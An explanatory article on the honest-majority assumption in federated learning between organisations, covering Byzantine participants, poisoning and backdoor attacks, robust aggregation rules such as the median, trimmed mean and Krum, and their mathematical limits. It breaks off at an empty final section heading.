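# The honest-majority assumption in federated learning between organisations

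## Federated learning between organisations

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that remain with several separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted the method because privacy law or commercial secrecy prevents them from pooling their records.

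Since the data stay where they are, nobody else can inspect them. A participant that trained carelessly, did not train at all, or made up its numbers for its own purposes still sends a long list of numbers, like everyone else. Most defences against such conduct rely on the honest-majority assumption, which is that fewer than half of the participants are dishonest. In a consortium of five companies, this means that no three of them will be hacked, careless or cheating at the same time.

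### One training round

Suppose that ten hospitals want a diagnostic model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. None of them has enough images by itself, and none may hand its images to the others. They agree on a design for the model and on a server to coordinate the work, which one of the hospitals or an outside company may run. The server holds no X-rays. A training round then has four steps:

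1. The server sends the current model to all ten hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own X-rays. For each batch of images, a program compares the model's answers with the radiologists' diagnoses and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.
3. Each hospital sends back its update, the difference between the parameters after training and before.
4. The server combines the ten updates by an aggregation rule and adds the result to the model.

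The simplest aggregation rule is the mean. If w stands for the model's parameters, uᵢ for the update from hospital i and n for the number of participants, the new model is

w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

Many systems weight the mean so that a hospital with more images has more influence on the result. The cycle then starts again from the new model. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) describes the same four steps for organisations in general. In the usual version, the server waits for every participant before it begins the next round.

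### Phones and organisations

Training across phones follows the same outline on a vastly different scale. Google has used it for its mobile keyboard and Apple for the "Hey Siri" voice trigger. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the standard reference on the subject, give typical figures for both settings:

| | Phones and other devices | Organisations |
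|---|---|---|
| Total number | a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Taking part in one round | 50 to 5,000, which the server samples | normally all |
| How often one participant takes part | usually once per model | potentially every round |
| Identity | the server cannot single out a device | the server knows each by name |
| Availability | a fraction at any time | almost always |

These differences both help and harm security. A dishonest hospital can influence the model in every round, and its update makes up a tenth of the mean, while a dishonest phone usually takes part only once, along with hundreds or thousands of others. But the server knows which hospital sent each update and can compare it with that hospital's earlier ones, which it cannot do for an anonymous phone that takes part only once.

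Estimates of how many organisations take part differ somewhat. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for as few as two but gives the usual number as dozens or hundreds. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives a range of two to a hundred, as do Avent and colleagues. Several prominent recent projects have numbers of participants near the bottom of that range.

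The Cancer AI Alliance consists of four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) reported in March that the four were trying out their shared platform on eight pilot projects. One aims to predict which patients with advanced cancer should receive early radiation to protect their bones. Researchers at Fred Hutch first choose a model using their own data and then send it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on about 70 per cent of its patient records and sends back the parameters. A central site merges them and returns the merged model for further training. The centres hold back the other 30 per cent to test the result.

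In drug discovery, nine pharmaceutical companies belong to the AI Structural Biology Network, which runs on technology from the software company Apheris. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, five members jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on more than 20,000 structures from their private archives. The resulting model outperformed every model trained on only one partner's data. Four members are now training another model, which predicts how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. The honest-majority assumption therefore applies to the five or four companies training each model, not to all nine members.

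Banks are at an earlier stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran fraud-detection experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one, participants trained a federated model on ten million artificial transactions, and it was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

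### Byzantine participants

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. The word comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. They can all attack or all retreat, but an attack by half of them would be a disaster. Some of the generals are traitors, who can send different messages to different colleagues. Suppose the generals follow the majority, and four favour attack while four favour retreat. A ninth, who is a traitor, can send "attack" to the first group and "retreat" to the second, so that four attack alone. Without unforgeable signatures on messages, loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors.

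The generals stood for computers. Shostak had first worked on the problem for a NASA-sponsored project on fault-tolerant machines, where a broken component was a more likely cause of failure than a traitor, and the term "Byzantine" still covers both. A Byzantine hospital may have a malicious employee, an intruder in its network or a faulty script that exports the wrong files. The definition is appealing because a defence that withstands every possible message works whatever the cause.

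Federated learning adds a difficulty that the Byzantine generals did not have. They only needed to agree, and either plan would do. Ten hospitals can agree on a ruined model, so a defence must also keep the model close to the one that the honest hospitals would have trained by themselves.

A Byzantine participant can do harm in quite different ways, some much easier to notice than others. Sabotage is the crudest. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack untargeted if it lowers the model's overall performance or stops the training from converging. If one of the ten hospitals did this, the model would misread X-rays of every sort, and the other hospitals would probably find out the first time they tested it.

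A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary performance almost intact. The attacker trains the model to react to a hidden trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray that makes the model return "healthy" whatever the lungs look like. Tests on ordinary images don't reveal the backdoor because none of them carries the mark. Several attackers can also divide the trigger between them, each inserting one fragment. Raj P V and colleagues describe this as harder to detect than a single shared pattern.

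Free-riders want to receive the model without doing the work, but they don't intend to harm it. They send random noise, or train on a small dataset and claim to have used a large one. Companies in the drug-discovery network have a clear motive to free-ride, because every member that takes part in a project receives the finished model. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations, and several were concerned that participants with little data gain more than they contribute.

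Participants can also send faulty updates by mistake. One of those interviewees, who worked in finance, pointed out that one organisation may use the label "location" for what another calls "address". A hospital that accidentally swaps two columns of diagnoses sends much the same update as one that swaps them on purpose. Such errors differ from heterogeneity, the ordinary variation between honest participants' data. For example, hospitals take CT scans differently, including how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye, and an update that reflects such a difference may look odd but still be correct.

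Attackers can corrupt a model in two ways. In data poisoning, they falsify the training data, for instance by changing diagnoses, and then run the agreed training program as usual. In model poisoning, they alter the update directly. Model poisoning gives them more freedom, because the update doesn't have to be one that training could have produced.

### Why one participant is enough to control a mean

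How much freedom becomes clear from the mean. Consider a single parameter. Nine hospitals send honest updates that add up to S, and the tenth wants the mean to come out as some target T. It sends 10T − S, and the mean becomes

(S + 10T − S) / 10 = T.

If nine honest hospitals each send +1 and the tenth wants the average to be −1, it sends −19. It can do the same for every parameter, so one hospital can dictate the whole model. Adding honest participants does not prevent this. With n participants, the dishonest one sends nT − S, where T is the average it wants and S is the sum of the honest updates, so it only has to send a larger false update.

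The attacker does not need to know S exactly either. The mean misses the target by a tenth of the error in the attacker's estimate. Estimating S becomes easy towards the end of training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out and S is close to zero. Raj P V and colleagues describe an attack of this type, called model replacement, in which the attacker replaces the shared model with its own.

A server could reject an update of −19 that arrives with nine updates of 1. Attackers therefore try to keep their updates similar to honest ones, and defenders replace the mean with rules that extreme values affect less, such as the median. These rules depend on honest updates outnumbering false ones. If the server has only the updates to judge by, no rule can guarantee a sound result once half of them are false.

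### Whose majority counts

If f of the n participants are Byzantine, the honest-majority assumption is that f is below n/2, so the honest share α = (n − f)/n is above one half. Under this assumption, at most four of ten hospitals can be Byzantine. Nobody knows f in advance, so the consortium has to set its defence to withstand an assumed number, f̂, which may be wrong.

"Honest" here means only that a participant follows the protocol. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) calls a party semi-honest if it follows every step but tries to work out the others' private data from what it receives. A semi-honest hospital threatens patients' privacy, but its updates are sound and it counts towards the honest share.

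The honest-majority assumption can apply to different groups. When a server applies a robust aggregation rule, most of the participants that send updates must be honest. In secure computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that produce a joint result without revealing the inputs, the assumption often applies instead to the servers that do the computation. For example, the ten hospitals might split each update into pieces that mean nothing separately and distribute them among three servers, which then calculate the mean together. If the protocol needs an honest majority, at least two of the three servers must be honest, even if all ten hospitals are. Honest servers don't prevent a hospital from sending a false update. If nine hospitals send 1 and the tenth sends −19, the servers will correctly compute a mean of −1.

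### Training without a server

In networks without a server, the majority that matters is the one among each participant's neighbours, the participants it is directly linked to. Avent and colleagues give several reasons for doing without a server: it is a single point of failure, it can become a bottleneck, and sometimes no suitable organisation exists to run it. Participants instead exchange updates directly. The communication graph, which shows who is linked to whom, is usually sparse, meaning that each participant has only a few neighbours. The ten hospitals would need 45 links to connect every pair, but only 15 if each had three neighbours.

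In each round, every hospital now trains its own copy of the pneumonia model, sends the result to its neighbours, and averages its copy with the ones it receives. It sends the parameters themselves rather than the changes to them, because there is no common starting model to measure a change against. There is never a single shared model. The ten copies start out different and, if all goes well, gradually converge as information passes from neighbour to neighbour. Somebody still has to choose the model and the training settings, so some decisions remain central.

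Organisations have so far shown little interest in serverless training. In every deployment that Kuo and colleagues found, a single trusted body coordinated the training, and contracts bound the participants. The interviewee from finance said that outside partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients". Serverless training between organisations is still mostly a research topic, but it is important for any group that cannot agree on whom to trust with the server.

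For such a group, an honest majority overall may not be enough. Suppose two of the ten hospitals are Byzantine, so that 80 per cent are honest. If both are neighbours of the same hospital, two of the three models it receives are false, and the six honest hospitals that are not its neighbours cannot outvote them. The Byzantine hospitals can also once again send different models to different neighbours, as the traitor could. Without a server, the usual requirement is therefore that f be below n/3, which lowers the limit for ten hospitals from four to three. In a sparse network, the layout of the links also matters.

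## Why robust averaging needs an honest majority

If every participant trusts the server, the limit on Byzantine participants rises from one third to just under one half. To tolerate that many, the server needs a better aggregation rule than the mean, because a single participant can control the mean. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that giving the updates different fixed weights doesn't help. The best-known alternatives are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) include all three in a benchmark of 17 defences in *SoK*.

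### The median and the trimmed mean

The server computes the coordinate-wise median by taking the middle value for each parameter separately. It computes the trimmed mean by sorting the values for each parameter, discarding the f̂ highest and the f̂ lowest, and averaging the remaining n − 2f̂.

In an example with seven hospitals and a single parameter, four honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three Byzantine ones each send 10. The plain mean is 4.9, far from the honest mean of 1.05. If the server instead trims three values at each end, it discards 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and all three tens. Only 1.2 remains, which is also the median. This is slightly above the honest mean, but an honest hospital sent it, and the result would be the same if the attackers had each sent ten million.

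Now the hospital that sent 1.2 turns Byzantine as well and sends 10. The sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The server again trims three values from each end, which leaves 10. The result was slightly off with three attackers, but adding a fourth lets them set it to any value they choose.

The trimmed mean works as long as f is no larger than f̂. A false value can survive above all the honest ones only if the f̂ values trimmed from the top are also false, which would take f̂ + 1 Byzantine participants. The same holds at the bottom, so every surviving value lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The server must have something left to average, so 2f̂ must be smaller than n, and f must therefore be below n/2. The median has the same limit but no f̂ to set. That is an advantage, because a trimmed mean with f̂ set too low can be arbitrarily wrong, as Chen, Zhang and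 Huang (2025) proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested both rules on recognising handwritten digits. They divided 60,000 images among 40 machines and made two of the machines Byzantine by reversing the labels on their images, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. These two machines trained as agreed and sent updates of ordinary size, but the accuracy of a simple model trained with the mean fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean.

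### Krum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Blanchard and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It withstands one Byzantine participant but not two. Suppose five honest hospitals each send 1, while two Byzantine hospitals collude to send 61 and 11. The mean of all seven values is 11, and the mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the values, so the server picks 11. Its total is 3,000, compared with 3,700 for each honest value. The attackers can make the server pick any number they like if one sends that number and the other sends whatever value makes the mean equal to it.

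Krum prevents this by leaving distant updates out of the sum. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to only the n − f̂ − 2 closest others, then picks the update with the lowest total. With f̂ = 2, it uses the three closest. Each honest hospital has three others that also sent 1, so its update has a total of zero, while the update of 11 has a total of 300.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if 2f + 2 is less than n and the honest updates don't vary too much. With seven hospitals, Krum therefore tolerates only two Byzantine ones, one fewer than the median. The earlier example with three tens shows why three is too many. With f̂ = 3, the server compares each update with only the two closest others. Each 10 is identical to the other two, so its total distance is zero and the server picks 10.

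In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analysed a slightly different version, in which the server compares each update with one more of the others. The total for each 10 then also includes its distance to an honest value, which is at least 8.8. The values 1.0 and 1.1 now tie for the lowest total, and either would be a good result. This version works whenever f is below n/2.

Krum uses only one hospital's update in each round and wastes the work of the others. A variant called MultiKrum averages several updates with the lowest totals. Practitioners generally prefer it, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). Their proof also requires f to be below n/2.

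### Why no rule can withstand half

A better rule would not raise the limit. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves that once at least half the participants are faulty (f ≥ n/2), no deterministic method can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of the right one. The proof compares two situations that the server cannot distinguish.

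Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and, for one parameter, hospitals 1 to 5 send +1 and hospitals 6 to 10 send −1. In one possible case, hospitals 1 to 5 are honest and +1 is the right update for their X-rays, while the other five are Byzantine and behave exactly as honest hospitals with different patients would. In the other case, hospitals 6 to 10 are honest and the first five are Byzantine. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so it must return the same result. But the right result is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so any number the server returns is wrong by at least 1 in one of them. If the two groups send +1,000 and −1,000 instead, the error is at least 1,000. The server therefore cannot guarantee any limit on the error in general when half the hospitals are Byzantine.

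With six Byzantine hospitals, the argument changes only slightly. Four hospitals send +1, four send −1, and the other two are Byzantine in both cases and may send anything.

Watching the hospitals over many rounds doesn't help the server either. The Byzantine group can invent a set of X-rays at the start and train on it as agreed, and its updates will then respond to the changing model just as honest ones would. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because in at least one of the two cases the server will be wrong at least half the time. Heterogeneity doesn't cause this problem, since the honest hospitals agree perfectly in both cases.

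The proof concerns the worst case. If five Byzantine hospitals each sent unrelated noise, the five honest updates would be the only ones that agreed, and a server might well identify them. But a defence that relies on this works only against attackers who don't coordinate.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on four premises. Every alternative to an honest majority gives up at least one of them.

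- The server has no outside data. If it had even a hundred X-rays with diagnoses that it trusted, it could try both +1 and −1 on them and keep whichever gave the better model. Each hospital could make the same test with its own X-rays.
- The server cannot tell who is honest. It may know all ten hospitals by name, but as far as it knows, any five of them could be the Byzantine ones. If audits had made it certain that hospital 3 was honest, it could side with hospital 3's group.
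- The server returns one result. If it could return two models, one for each group, the honest hospitals would have a good model in either case and would only need to work out which one it was. Yin and colleagues mention research along these lines, known as list-decodable learning, on data that are mostly false.
- Byzantine participants can do anything, and it costs them nothing. Cryptographic checks can restrict what they send, and penalties can make lying expensive. A check on the calculations alone would not be enough, though, because the Byzantine hospitals in the proof calculate correctly from invented X-rays.

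The proof also assumes that the server is honest, but this assumption favours the defenders, because a dishonest server could send out any model regardless of how many hospitals were honest.

### Defences from 2026

Newer defences examine much more than the size of the numbers participants send. They still depend on identifying the honest group of participants, and many do this by assuming the majority is honest.

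*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) introduced CRAFT, a defence that uses the compression many systems apply to updates to save bandwidth. Compression loses some detail, and a false update may lose different detail from an honest one. The server compresses each update the same way and records five statistics, such as how much the update's direction changes and how much smaller the file becomes. It looks for the region where most participants' statistics lie, gives each participant less weight the further its statistics are from that region, and takes a weighted median of the updates.

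Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 9 malicious participants out of 25, using six attacks on each of three datasets. It was the most accurate of the methods they compared in 7 of the 18 combinations, and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11. All participants drew their data from the same distribution, which made the honest group easier to find. CRAFT doesn't require the value of f as an input, but it does require f to be below n/2. Its designers consider this necessary for any defence that relies on majority structure, because a malicious majority would determine what the server treats as normal.

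*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) deals with backdoors and also assumes an honest majority. The server first finds the layers where participants' updates differ most, because a backdoor tends to be concentrated in a few layers. It groups the participants by their updates to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest group, which must contain at least half of the participants plus one. A second stage corrects cases where the server trusted a malicious participant or distrusted an honest one. Finally, where an update still looks malicious, the server replaces its suspicious layers with those of a similar participant that it trusts.

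In the paper's tests, backdoor attacks succeeded less than 2.1 per cent of the time, and the server wrongly flagged fewer than 10 per cent of honest participants, compared with 31 to 32 per cent for the nearest comparable defence. But for ten hospitals, "half plus one" is six, so if four are Byzantine, all six honest hospitals must be in the same group. If six Byzantine hospitals formed the largest group, the server could "repair" honest updates with layers that contain the backdoor.

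### How far the result can be from the honest mean

An honest majority doesn't guarantee a good result, only a limit on how bad it can be. In the example with seven hospitals, the attackers still raised the result from 1.05 to 1.2. Allouah and colleagues proposed what is now a common measure of such errors. Let F be the result of the aggregation rule, x̄ the mean of the honest updates, and V their variance, which is their average squared distance from x̄. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if

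‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κV

for every possible set of n updates, whichever n − f of them are honest. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example, the squared error is 0.0225 and the variance is 0.0125, so κ can't be lower than 1.8 for that rule with three Byzantine hospitals out of seven.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose that six of ten hospitals send 0, four send 1, and up to four are Byzantine. The six that sent 0 may be the honest ones. Their variance is then zero, which allows no error, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest ones may instead be the four that sent 1 and two that sent 0. The rule receives the same inputs, so it still returns 0. The honest mean is now 2/3 and the variance is 2/9, so the squared error is 4/9. This is twice the variance, so κ must be at least 2, which matches the formula for n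 = 10 and f = 4.

The denominator, n − 2f, is the number by which honest participants outnumber Byzantine ones. As this lead shrinks, nearly all the honest participants in the second case sent 1. Their mean approaches 1 and their variance approaches zero, but the rule still has to return 0, so the error grows much larger than the variance. With 499 Byzantine participants out of 1,000, κ is at least 249.5. With ten hospitals, this lower bound is at most 2, which it reaches when four are Byzantine, and with five there is no guarantee.

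The table gives this lower bound for ten hospitals, along with each rule's upper bound on κ from published proofs. The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the median follow from formulas by Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum follow from formulas by Bareilles and colleagues. For rules that need f̂, the figures assume that it equals f.

| Byzantine hospitals out of ten | Lower bound for any rule | Trimmed mean, at most | Median, at most | Krum, at most | MultiKrum, at most |
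|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| 5 | no guarantee | – | – | – | – |

Some of these figures are much too pessimistic for so few participants. With four Byzantine hospitals, the median and the trimmed mean still fall between the lowest and highest honest values. None of the six honest values can be more than √5 standard deviations from their mean, so κ is at most 5 for both rules, not 36. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact values for both rules as an open problem.

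None of the figures depends on the size of the model, unlike Yin and colleagues' earlier guarantee for the median. That guarantee required the Byzantine share to stay below one half by a margin that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of machines. Ten hospitals training a model with a million parameters could not meet that condition.

κ also determines how good the finished model can be. During training, participants follow the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters so as to reduce the model's error. Training is finished when the gradient is close to zero. Allouah and colleagues proved that with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient falls to at most

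4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ\*)/T.

Here T is the number of training steps, ℓ₀ is the error at the start, ℓ\* is the lowest possible error, and L measures how abruptly the gradient can change. G² limits the variance between honest participants' gradients, so it measures heterogeneity. More training shrinks only the second term. If all honest hospitals had identical data, G would be zero and the attackers could do no lasting damage. In practice hospitals' data differ, and this heterogeneity can also lower the number of Byzantine participants that a rule withstands.

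A small error can still move the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the four honest hospitals send −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the three Byzantine ones send −10. The honest mean is 0.125, but the median of all seven is −0.1, so the server lowers a parameter it should have raised. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe this kind of attack, called inner product manipulation. It works because many robust rules limit the distance between the result and the honest mean but not the angle between them.

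Allouah and colleagues use a method they call nearest neighbour mixing to reduce κ. Before applying the median or another rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f̂ updates closest to it, including itself. The guaranteed κ then becomes 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). With ten Byzantine participants out of 1,000, the figure for the median drops from 4.1 to 0.4. For ten hospitals, however, the formula gives no improvement in any row of the table. Mixing may still help them in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Mixing also leaves the limit of one half unchanged.

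### Which results count as acceptable

κ is one way of saying what a good enough result is. Computer scientists who study agreement between machines have long used another, called a validity condition, which specifies where the result may lie in relation to the honest inputs. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, compared several such conditions and found that an honest majority is enough for some of them but not for others.

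The classic condition, convex validity, requires the result to be a weighted average of honest updates. For a single parameter, the result only has to lie between the lowest and highest honest values, as the median does. With more parameters, the condition is much harder to satisfy. If there is no attacker and three honest hospitals send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This violates the condition because the entries of any weighted average of the three updates add up to 1.

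For a model with d parameters trained by n participants, convex validity is possible only if the number of Byzantine participants, f, is less than n/(d + 1). A group of ten hospitals could withstand four Byzantine members if the model had one parameter, three if it had two, and none if it had nine. Real models have millions of parameters, so no consortium is large enough to guarantee convex validity with even one Byzantine member.

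Cambus and colleagues therefore proposed a looser condition, that the result must lie inside the smallest ball containing all the honest updates. This is also too strict, since the number of Byzantine participants a rule can withstand still falls as the number of parameters grows. But if the result may lie slightly outside the ball, an honest majority is enough, whatever the size of the model. Their best rule always returns a result whose distance from the ball's centre is at most √2 (about 1.4) times the radius. Several existing rules also satisfy this relaxed condition, with larger multiples that depend on the Byzantine share.

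The resulting guarantee may be weak. The result can be up to 2.4 times the radius away from the honest mean, and the radius depends on the most unusual honest participant. If nine hospitals treat adults and the tenth treats children, the children's hospital may send an honest update far from all the others. The ball then has to be large enough to include that update, which lets attackers move the result further from the honest mean.

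## How small numbers weaken the assumption

Robust aggregation works only while fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. Nobody can be sure of that in advance, and the odds depend on the size of the group. Suppose that each participant has a 20 per cent chance of being Byzantine, independently of the others. A group of five loses its honest majority if three or more members are Byzantine, which has a probability of 5.8 per cent. For ten participants the probability of losing the majority is 3.3 per cent, and for a hundred it is about one in 50 billion. On average a fifth of the members are Byzantine in all three cases, but the share is more likely to be far from that average in a small group.

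| Participants | Byzantine participants tolerated | Chance of losing the majority if each is Byzantine with probability 10% | The same with probability 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.09% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.16% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 49 | practically zero | practically zero |

The 10 and 20 per cent are illustrations, not measured rates.

A group with an even number of members can tolerate no more Byzantine members than a group with one fewer. The four centres of the Cancer AI Alliance could tolerate only one, the same as a group of three, so the fourth centre adds a possible attacker but no extra tolerance. Without a server, fewer than a third of the members can be Byzantine. If each participant has a 20 per cent chance of being Byzantine, the probability of exceeding that limit is 26 per cent with five participants and 12 per cent with ten.

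A larger group is safer only if each member is more likely to be honest than not. If each member had a 60 per cent chance of being Byzantine, a group of a hundred would lack an honest majority about 98 per cent of the time.

Members may also differ in how likely they are to fail. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Giridharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that assuming "up to f machines can fail" is too simple, and that designers of protocols that let computers reach agreement should use each machine's own probability of failure. If five hospitals each have a 20 per cent chance of being Byzantine, the probability of losing the honest majority is 5.8 per cent. If four have a 5 per cent chance and the fifth has an 80 per cent chance, the average is still 20 per cent, but the probability of losing the majority falls to 1.1 per cent, because one unreliable hospital cannot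 outvote four others. Shared weaknesses raise the probability, because if several hospitals use the same software supplier, one break-in there could give an attacker control of them all.

### The cost of guessing f

A consortium also has to choose f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine participants. Chen and colleagues showed that guessing this number too low is much worse than guessing it too high.

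If f̂ is below f, the model's error can grow without limit as training continues, whatever the starting model and the size of the training steps. If f̂ is at least f, the error is limited, but the limit rises with f̂. In terms of κ, which compares the squared error with the variance of the honest updates, no rule that withstands f̂ Byzantine participants can guarantee a κ below

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

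Krum combined with nearest neighbour mixing achieves a κ of at most 84 times this bound. The best possible error therefore depends on f̂ as the formula predicts, but its actual size is uncertain by up to a factor of 84.

Guarding against attackers can introduce error even when there are none. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, six send 0 and four send 1. With f̂ set to 4, the server has to return 0. If all ten hospitals are honest, their mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.24, so the squared error is 0.16, two-thirds of the variance.

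The table gives the lower bound on κ for ten participants.

| Assumed number (f̂) | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.125 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

The median has no f̂ to set, but it still loses accuracy when every participant is honest. Chen and colleagues credit the results for f = 0 to Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. For ten honest participants, their formula gives the median a κ of 0.67, the same as a trimmed mean with f̂ = 4. A consortium that uses the median therefore always accepts the accuracy loss that comes with the highest level of protection.

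Small groups also have few values of f̂ to choose from, so raising f̂ by one changes the bound substantially. With five participants, one of them Byzantine, raising f̂ from 1 to 2 triples the bound, from 0.33 to 1. With a hundred participants, 20 of them Byzantine, raising f̂ from 20 to 21 increases the bound only from 0.33 to 0.36.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on heterogeneity. Chen and colleagues divided 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes such as cats and trucks, among 16 participants. They trained a model with the trimmed mean, with no Byzantine participants or with four that sent random noise. The table shows the percentage of test images the model classified correctly; guessing would get 10% right.

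| f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

With four attackers, setting f̂ to 3 instead of 4 ruined the model whether participants had similar or very different data. Setting it to 7 reduced performance by less than two percentage points when the data were similar, but by 11 when they were very different. With no attackers and very different data, the same setting reduced performance by 22 points. A consortium whose members have similar data can therefore set f̂ as high as possible with little loss, but one that formed because its members have different patients would lose much more. Random noise is a crude attack, though, and a more careful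 one could do more harm even when f̂ is high enough.

### When only some participants take part

Normally every organisation takes part in every round, but a hospital may be offline, or the server may ask only a few participants each time to save bandwidth. An ordinary robust rule then needs an honest majority among the participants that respond, which an honest majority in the whole group doesn't guarantee.

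Suppose that six of 20 hospitals are Byzantine and the server draws five at random. There are 15,504 possible draws, and 2,036 of them contain at least three Byzantine hospitals, so the chance of a Byzantine majority is 13 per cent in each round. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the general formula. If the server draws k of N participants, the probability that exactly i of them are Byzantine is

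C(f, i) × C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Over W independent rounds, a probability of P per round becomes 1 − (1 − P)^W. In the example, the chance of at least one Byzantine majority is 76 per cent after ten rounds and 99.9 per cent after 50.

A smaller sample is usually riskier, but the risk doesn't change smoothly with sample size. Drawing four hospitals instead of five raises the risk per round from 13 to 34 per cent, because two Byzantine hospitals are now enough to make up half. Drawing 13 or more removes the risk, since six is less than half of 13. Any sample of more than 2f participants is safe.

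The risk can be higher when participation is not random. Maric and Abbas point out that attackers can choose when to take part, for example by staying away when many honest participants are present. Attackers also gain influence if they are online more reliably than honest participants. If the six Byzantine hospitals are always online and the 14 honest ones respond in only two rounds out of five, about half of the updates the server receives will be Byzantine. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server skip or delay rounds with too few participants and limit the influence of those that take part unusually often.

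They also stress that losing the majority in one round doesn't necessarily ruin the model. The attackers may not fully exploit the opportunity, and later rounds may repair the damage. But some damage is permanent. Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026), in *SWB-DM*, ran Krum with 20 participants, six of them Byzantine, and drew two per round. Krum can't guarantee anything with only two participants, and in the seventh round it selected a corrupted model. This turned 545,066 of the 545,098 parameters into "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation, and the other 32 overflowed to infinity. Honest participants could not resume training from such a model.

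The median failed differently in the same setting. With only two values, the program always took the lower one, which was usually the attacker's. Accuracy stayed at exactly 10 per cent for all 20 rounds because the model gave every image the same label.

A rule can also fail well before attackers reach half. Bulyan, which combines repeated Krum-style selection with a trimmed mean, needs at least 4f̂ + 3 participants to tolerate f̂ attackers. Saranraj and colleagues drew 11 participants per round, which just meets the requirement for f̂ = 2, and accuracy was about 52 per cent under two sophisticated attacks. When they raised the Byzantine share from 20 to 30 per cent, f̂ rose to 3 and the requirement to 15, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent under both attacks.

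In another test, Krum nominally met its own condition, with ten participants per round and f̂ = 2, but inner product manipulation still reduced accuracy to 10 per cent. Saranraj and colleagues conclude that meeting the condition isn't enough against this attack. Another possible explanation is that f̂ was too low in some rounds. Four of the 20 participants were Byzantine, so a random draw of ten contains three or four of them 29 per cent of the time.

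### How many to draw

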